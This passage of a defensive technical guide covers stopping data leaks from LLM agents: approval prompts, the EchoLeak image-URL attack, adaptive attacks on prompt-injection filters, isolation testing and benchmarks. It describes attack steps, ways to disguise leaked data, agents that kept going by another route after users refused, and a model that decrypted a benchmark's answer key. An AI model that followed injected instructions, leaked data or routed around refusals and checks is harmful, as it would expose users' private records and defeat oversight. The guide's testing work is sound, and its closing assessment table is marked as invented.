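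Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers with more to lose might be more careful. But reviews have also failed in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. For example, a user who approves a routine request to run a script also approves whatever commands are inside it.

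Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set. The study also warns that people may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a system that learns from past approvals could mistake these for preferences.

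### How much a better prompt helps

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and divided them among four versions of an approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
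| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the data's history linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user can compare this with the original instruction without searching the log. The improvement over the full log may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Linking the history also made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

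These conditions favoured the reviewers, who had only 12 decisions to make, had nothing else to do, and saw harmful requests often enough to stay alert. Even so, at a 24.2% approval rate, an attacker would need about four attempts on average to get a request approved, unless a refusal led someone to investigate.

Asking users for confirmation may still be worthwhile when requests are rare and specific. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard that checks outgoing web requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user exactly what the agent would send and asks for confirmation. Anthropic's figures offer some indirect support for asking less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read some of what they are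 asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

The common commercial alternative is a second model that reviews each action. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment, far more than the testers did, but missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. A company that adopts such a reviewer gets a lower error rate, but its claim then depends on a model's judgement, as it would with FlowSeal. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, says that users may have little or no control over how these reviewers decide.

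### Links and images on the user's screen

A link or an image in an agent's answer can carry data out in its address even if the agent has no network access. The request comes from the user's browser, so it doesn't pass through a firewall around the agent.

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this in 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack worked:

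1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal data.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts some of that data in the address of an image in its answer.
4. The browser loads the image automatically, so the data leaves without a click.

To the employee, this would look like a broken image. Microsoft had a filter for malicious emails and another that removed links from answers, but the attack got past both. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, so the attack went through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the list. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it, and knew of no attacks on customers.

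*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same assistant in which the user had to click a link. The link contained stolen data in invisible characters, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong with it. Telegram and Slack open links in messages to build a preview, and PromptArmor, a security company, warns that this sends the data as soon as the agent replies, without a click.

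### Copying data into another service

The third route doesn't require an attacker. An employee who wants help with a difficult letter may paste a customer's record into a public chatbot, which sends the record to a service the company never assessed.

People often paste data into AI services. Dataconomy's *AI is now the number one channel for data exfiltration* (2025) reports a survey by the security company LayerX in which 77% of employees pasted data into AI tools, with 82% of this activity going through personal accounts outside their employer's control. These figures include harmless text. Netskope, another security company, provides a closer measure by counting cases of users sending *sensitive* data to AI apps. The average organisation had 223 a month, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. Both companies sell products that monitor such activity,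 and none of these figures measures how often an unauthorised person read the data.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's 2026 DBIR, which found that 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts. That figure is more relevant here than the report's 45%, which covers regular users of any AI, authorised or not. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes the 45% differently, saying that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to that level.

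Labeling a document doesn't necessarily stop people from copying it. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* says that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the uploads set off security alerts and an internal review. By the time the alerts could start an investigation, the data had already left. The agency had given the acting director special access to ChatGPT that was meant to be short-term and limited, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley.

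### Giving an agent a hostile file

A user can also bring an attack into the system. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of class slides from UT Austin, points out that the attacker never has to log in, because the user delivers the text. That text may be in a code repository that a programmer downloads, or, for the furniture company's employee, it could be the warranty letter.

A user might upload a customer's letter to Records, the agent instance that can read the customer database, and ask whether the claim in it is valid. The engineers trusted Records because they expected it never to receive text from outsiders, but the uploaded letter may contain malicious instructions. If the user's chat window displays images, those instructions can make Records answer with an image link that contains a customer record in its URL. Loading the image then sends the record to the attacker's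 server.

The user probably wouldn't notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs that included hidden instructions. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

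With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure". This rose to 20.0% with a reminder next to every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task. With the alert, only 17.2% could describe what had happened. In the email task, where checking took more effort, the alert raised the rate from 9.3% to 15%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for the three groups, so the exact differences between warnings are uncertain, but most people in every group missed the attack. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

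### Controls that don't depend on attention

The most direct way to prevent leaks through links and images is to display an agent's answers as plain text. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. Message previews need a separate setting. Willison (2024) explains that an app can tell Slack not to create previews for the messages it posts.

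OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the less restrictive rule that OpenAI uses. An agent may automatically load only addresses that a separate web crawler has already found on the public web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, so these addresses are unlikely to contain private data. For any other address, the agent has to find a different source or the user sees a warning. A deceived agent could still reveal a little private data by choosing between public addresses, just as the Reader could by choosing which link to open. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* cautions that the safeguard helps only in products whose developers have adopted it.

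For copied data, the company needs labels that a program enforces. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built labels each file with the sources of its contents, and new files inherit these labels, much as later results do in GAAP. Renaming invoice rows as report.csv therefore doesn't remove their label. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" and the system blocks the action. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking what it flagged reduced one agent's harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. However, the monitor can track only what it observes, so if an employee pastes the rows into a personal chatbot, the rows lose their label unless her work computer blocks the paste.

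A company that still wants human approval can limit each approval to one exact action. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the tool, file and recipient that the person reviewed, and require a new check if any of these change. NVIDIA likewise recommends a new approval every time an action would cross the isolation boundary, and it rejects "allow once, run many". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that an "always allow" button is dangerous because each click expands what the agent may do. But asking every time produces more prompts, so NVIDIA puts firm limits first and keeps approval for infrequent, unforeseen cases. Some actions, such as changing the agent's own configuration files, should stay blocked even if the user approves them.

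Restricted modes remove many of these decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to saved copies of web pages and turns off agent mode, live connectors, file downloads and images in responses. OpenAI released it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. An organisation's administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, if the work requires it, but each exception may give data another way to leak.

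Lockdown Mode doesn't keep hostile text away from the model. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Willison (2026), instructions in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. The mode also can't control what the user does with that answer after copying it elsewhere.

### Supervising both the Reader and Records

The company can apply these controls to the employee's own work:

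| What she does | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the agents' answers | Both windows show plain text, with no images, clickable links or previews | She can type an address by hand |
| Looks up an order in Records | She chooses an order number and a question from lists, and can't upload files | Records can look up the wrong order if she picks it |
| Asks about a customer's letter | A fresh instance reads it, with no access to the database | A misleading summary |
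| Copies part of a record | Her computer allows pasting only into the company's reply form, which keeps the label | She can retype or photograph the text |
| Approves a warranty letter | The form shows the full text, the recipient and the source of each fact, and any later change cancels the approval | She can approve a harmful letter |

The reply form should check the labels before she sees the draft. If the draft contains another customer's data or an internal note, the program blocks it, and she can't override the block. Her approval then covers only what the program can't judge, such as whether the draft promises a repair that the company doesn't offer.

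The number of approvals matters too. If the company sends 1,000 replies a day and 20 of them are warranty letters, she should review only those 20. The gate can answer the 980 delivery questions with its fixed template. Having her approve those too would add little protection and make her less likely to read the warranty letters carefully.

The company's main claim also has to change, because it covers the addresses of pages the Reader opens but not those the employee's browser loads. The engineers should add those addresses to the claim and include her browser's settings in the trusted base. They should also state that the claim doesn't cover what she retypes, photographs or tells someone.

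## Testing an isolation claim

The furniture company's claim now depends on a long list of components working correctly. Engineers can refute the claim by getting protected data out or by finding that one of those components fails. They can't prove it by testing, but finding no leak or failure is stronger evidence if they tried hard to break the system.

Isolation is meant to hold even after hostile text has deceived a model, so testers can run many of the tests without deceiving one.

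### The procedure

1. List every resource that two instances share and every route out of the system. Check the list against the running system, because documentation can be wrong, as it was for AWS's Sandbox mode.
2. Assume that one instance is fully compromised. Replace the Reader with a short program that uses the Reader's machine and credentials and sends whatever the tester chooses. Then do the same with the Sender and with Records.
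3. Plant marked data in every place that holds something secret.
4. Attack each boundary separately. If the gate and the mail server both check the recipient, switch off the gate's check while testing the mail server's, so that one doesn't hide a fault in the other.
5. Record what leaves the system, not only what the agents say they did.
6. Repeat the tests after every change of model, tool or configuration.

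Using a program in step 2 avoids the common mistake of treating a model's failure to get past the boundary as evidence that the boundary is secure. The model may simply have refused or given up, as some did in SandboxEscapeBench. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Tests with models are still worth running because a model may find a route that the tester didn't think of.

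The tester also has to follow an agent's output to whatever opens it later. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven cases of coding agents escaping their sandboxes through trusted software outside the sandbox. At the furniture company, that software could be a spreadsheet program the employee uses to open the Reader's log. Karliner sells agent security, but his advice is sensible. He recommends checking that the system actually stops a forbidden action, and including cases where a tool fails or something blocks the agent's task.

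Before relying on a test that detects no leaks, the engineers should open the gate and leak data on purpose. If the test still detects nothing, it is broken.

### Marked data

Marked data is fake data that the engineers can recognise if it leaks. They create records for fictional customers and put a unique string in each one, such as "KESTREL-7041" in an internal note. They also put a different string in each of Records' log, the case file and the password store. If a string turns up in outgoing traffic, the engineers can tell where it came from, and the leak exposes no real customer's data.

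Searching for the exact string works only if the data leaves unchanged.

| How the data leaves | What an exact search finds | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The marker | The same search |
| Paraphrased | Nothing | A person or model that knows the planted facts |
| Encoded, for example in Base64 | Nothing | Decoding the common formats, then searching again |
| Split over several requests | Nothing | Joining all traffic to each destination before searching |
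| As a choice, such as which link to open | Nothing | The two-run comparison |

In the AgentLeak study, searching for exact markers detected only 8% of the leaks in a labelled sample, so the engineers should also plant odd facts that survive rewording, such as a customer who ordered a sofa for a pony. Many filters that look for meaning miss encoded text. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who write instructions in Base64 or ASCII art, and a deceived agent could disguise stolen data the same way.

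If an agent encrypts the data before leaking it, searching the output will not find it. The tester can instead measure the mutual information between the hidden and recovered data, as Metere did, but this works only for hiding methods the tester has programmed.

Testers should record outgoing traffic as close to the outside as possible: at the mail server after the final recipient list is set, at the web proxy, at the name server, and at a test server that stands in for the attacker's. In the Silent Egress experiments, the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks.

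### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | A forbidden route exists on paper, or the claim needs an assumption nobody has stated | Whether the running system matches the design |
| Formal proof | No forbidden flow exists for any input, within a mathematical model of the system | Anything the model leaves out |
| Benchmark | How several systems compare on the same attacks | How each would do against other attacks |
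| Adaptive red-teaming | A working attack exists, and roughly how much effort it takes to find | Whether a better attacker would succeed where this one failed |

Design review should come first because it takes little effort and can save a lot of testing. A diagram of the furniture company's routes would have shown that the shared case file bypassed the gate. But a reviewer who trusted AWS's description of its network mode would have approved a system that leaked.

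### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input, which testing cannot do. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) gives a well-known example, a computer-checked proof about a very small operating-system kernel of the same name. The kernel divides a machine into partitions, and a policy sets which partitions may send information to which others. The proof shows that no other information flows between them, under a form of the "no flow except these" definition. It applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not just a simplified design.

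In the proof, all the software in the partitions is malicious and works together, and the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration. But Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They also require a configuration in which devices can't write directly to memory.

Trying to prove the property for the seL4 kernel exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on it for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference might be able to tell whether another partition still held one. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every such reference where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. A tester could easily have missed this channel because nothing looks wrong in ordinary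 use.

The proof leaves out timing because its mathematical model doesn't represent how long operations take. It therefore provides little evidence about what one partition can learn by measuring delays. Murray and colleagues name some channels that certainly existed, such as shared processor caches. A partition could also overrun its time slot by making a kernel request just before the slot ended. *Time Protection* (2018) likewise states that channels through stored data can in principle be eliminated completely, as the seL4 proof showed, but that timing channels need separate treatment. The furniture company's claim also excludes timing, so running its agents on seL4 wouldn't provide the missing assurance.

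The information-flow work took about 51 person-months, on top of an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness that took around 25 person-years. Few companies could pay for that, and nobody can prove such a property of a language model's behaviour. The gate is a better candidate for proof because it is short, ordinary code. But even a proof about the kernel wouldn't help if the gate's rule let through the wrong field.

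### AgentDojo

The usual evidence for the models themselves is a benchmark score. AgentDojo, published by researchers at ETH Zurich in 2024, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for prompt injection. It simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, calendar and files. Each test combines a legitimate task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of tasks in version 1.2.1, 560 of them in the office setting.

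After each run, ordinary code checks what happened in the simulated accounts and mailboxes, instead of relying on a model's judgment or the agent's own report. The benchmark measures how many legitimate tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker's task succeeds.

Researchers still use AgentDojo in October 2026. *Heads of Security* (2026) runs it alongside AgentDyn and WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse websites. But the attack texts supplied with AgentDojo don't change, so developers can build a defence that recognises those texts and little else. Models have also improved. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would get an excellent score even if it did nothing.

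Ma and colleagues built an adaptive version, in which a language model rewrites the attack up to six times and learns only whether each attempt worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. When the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, attacks on the PIGuard system succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user spelled out the whole action. The injected text no longer had to contain anything the filter would recognize as an instruction, because the user had asked the agent to take its tasks from the document.

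Designs that restrict what the agent can do held up better. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording an attack doesn't help against systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, if those systems' policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in legitimate tasks completed on four of the five models.

Low attack rates can also come from an agent that does very little. In *Render Before Reading*, a 2026 study of a prompt-injection defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack rate of zero under the default instructions, partly because it often put off vague financial requests. The study therefore instructs the agent to act without asking for clarification. It also notes that AgentDojo's strict check doesn't count a transfer to the wrong account as a successful attack. That rule would work poorly for exfiltration, because a customer's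 record sent to a mistyped address has still leaked.

The furniture company could learn something from a good AgentDojo score about how often hostile email deceives the Reader, but the benchmark wouldn't test the gate, the virtual machines or the mail server.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

Someone who wants to steal data can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had studied them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others against users who try to get forbidden content from a model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

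All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how well they worked, and using the best ones to propose more. For the agent tests, one language model wrote new attacks and another rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a result of "failed" alone doesn't show which attempts came closer to working. The search had up to 800 tries on each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against two models.

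| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted attack | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (filters instructions) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

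GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the standard attack without a defence, but the search defeated the model in three-quarters of the scenarios. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search tried, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because many people worked on each scenario, while the search ran once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. A company with a small budget should probably do both, starting with the automated search because it can run overnight.

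These results are weaker evidence about isolation than they may seem. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the fixed plans in those designs would have defeated the attack in most of the scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the next step depends on that text. At the furniture company, those tasks are the warranty claims.

Attacks also have to target the system that the company will use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, while a search against GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time. A library of attacks developed on small open models could therefore make the company's system look safer than it is.

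### How many runs are enough

Suppose the engineers run 300 attacks and see no leak. If each run leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

If 300 runs show no exfiltration, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of 300 runs would show no exfiltration less than 5% of the time.

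A rate just below 1% could still be disastrous, and rarer leaks take far more runs to find.

| True leak rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a leak | Chance of at least one leak in 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | About 1,500 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5% |

A 300-run test would miss a 1-in-500 leak more than half the time. At that leak rate, an attacker who sent the company 500 emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one leak. One observed leak in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the leak rate to about 1.6%, but the company claims that the attacker learns nothing beyond the permitted fields, so a single leak refutes the claim. The engineers should look for the cause before calculating a rate.

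The bound also holds only if the test detects every leak. If exact markers detect only 8% of leaks, as in AgentLeak, 300 clean runs are consistent with a leak rate of about 12%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the attacks that the engineers tried. The formula treats the runs as a random sample of what the system will face, but an attacker doesn't choose emails at random. For PIGuard, zero successes with the standard attack would have justified a very low bound for that attack, but the adapted attack succeeded 28% of the time. Running one hostile email 300 times tests only that email, so the engineers should use many attacks and report how many different ones they tried.

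An average success rate also can't predict what repeated attacks will achieve. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, repeated five attack tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must work nearly every time and others hardly ever.

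The two-run comparison also needs many replies when a model writes them. Suppose a secret raises the share of replies containing a certain phrase from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineers would need almost 1,600 replies from each version. Template replies are much easier to test, because any difference between the versions is a failure.

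### Scores for sandboxes

The *agent sandbox taxonomy* is a public attempt to give buyers something close to a single score for comparing products, in place of all this work. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and the actions an agent may take, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A 2 means that software enforces the limit, a 3 means that the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and a 4 means that the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox. The Reader's machine would get a 4 for the database password, because the password isn't on that machine.

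According to TechRadar, the scheme counts data exfiltration as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. This is a reasonable minimum, but a system can meet it and still leak data. A network filter like Claude Cowork's would score at least 2, but data still left Cowork through an approved address. The rule also omits the layer for permitted actions, so a Sender that could email anyone might pass.

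The scores are uncertain. The project supplies a program that tests a real sandbox, but it has rated nearly all of its 26 products from their documentation. TechRadar's writer tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and found that public reports left out most of what he needed. The network boundary, which looked like a 2, failed. He also notes that the scheme rates whether logs exist, but not how quickly a person learns of a problem or whether anyone can shut the agent down. The furniture company could use the seven layers as a checklist and fill in the scores from its own tests.

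### Official guidance

CAISI advises people testing agents to keep extending shared benchmarks, design new attacks for each new system, report results for each task as well as the average, and try each attack more than once. Its evidence comes from testing a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 on AgentDojo. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a joint exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that the testers hadn't used to develop it. The model is old, but the gap between old and new attacks matches what Nasr and colleagues found a year later.

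CAISI also added tasks that matter more for exfiltration, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and published the extended benchmark as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Reporting tasks separately is useful because an average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as a bulk theft of files, which may be the most serious result even if its success rate is low.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so testers can get more reusable attacks by developing them on the most resistant model available.

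None of this gives a company a pass mark. According to MeriTalk, CAISI was still asking companies in January 2026 how they measure the security of agents so that it could develop guidelines. For now, a company has to set its own pass mark and write it down before the tests begin.

### A one-page assessment

The furniture company's engineers could report their work as follows. **Every figure and result in this assessment is invented.**

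| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who writes emails and web pages, and controls everything the Reader outputs, learns nothing from customers' records except the status and delivery date of orders under the attacker's own address |
| System | Version 14, with all models, tools and settings fixed on 1 October |
| Marked data | 40 fake customers, plus separate markers in the logs, case files and password store |
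| Pass mark, set in advance | No leak in any test, and no failed assumption left unrepaired |
| Not tested | Timing, flaws in the hypervisor, the model provider's handling of prompts, and anything the employee retypes or says |

| Boundary | Test | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to Records | A program replaced the Reader and sent 3,000 hostile requests | No marked data reached the test attacker | Leak rate below 0.1% for these requests |
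| Gate | Two copies of the system, differing in one secret, answered the same 2,000 emails | All replies identical | No sign that secrets affect template replies |
| Mail server | A program replaced the connector and added a hidden recipient 300 times | The server rejected all 300 | Rate below 1%; two engineers also reviewed the code |
| Name lookups from Records' machine | 50 lookups of unapproved names | All 50 got out | Failed. The latest machine image lacked the filter. After the repair, the filter blocked all 50 |
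| Warranty letters | Four people and an automated search made 1,500 attempts | No marked data from outside the customer's own file; detectors caught 90% of deliberate leaks | Rate below about 0.22% for these attacks |
| Employee's windows | 200 answers containing image links | Her browser requested none of them | Rate below 1.5% |

The engineers approve automatic replies to delivery questions. Warranty letters contain more than a status and a date, so the main claim doesn't cover them. The engineers approve those letters only if the employee reviews them. They also make a separate claim that a letter contains nothing from outside the customer's own file, and approval depends on that claim too. They add the name-lookup test to the script that builds each new machine, and will repeat every test when a model, connector, machine image or firewall rule changes.
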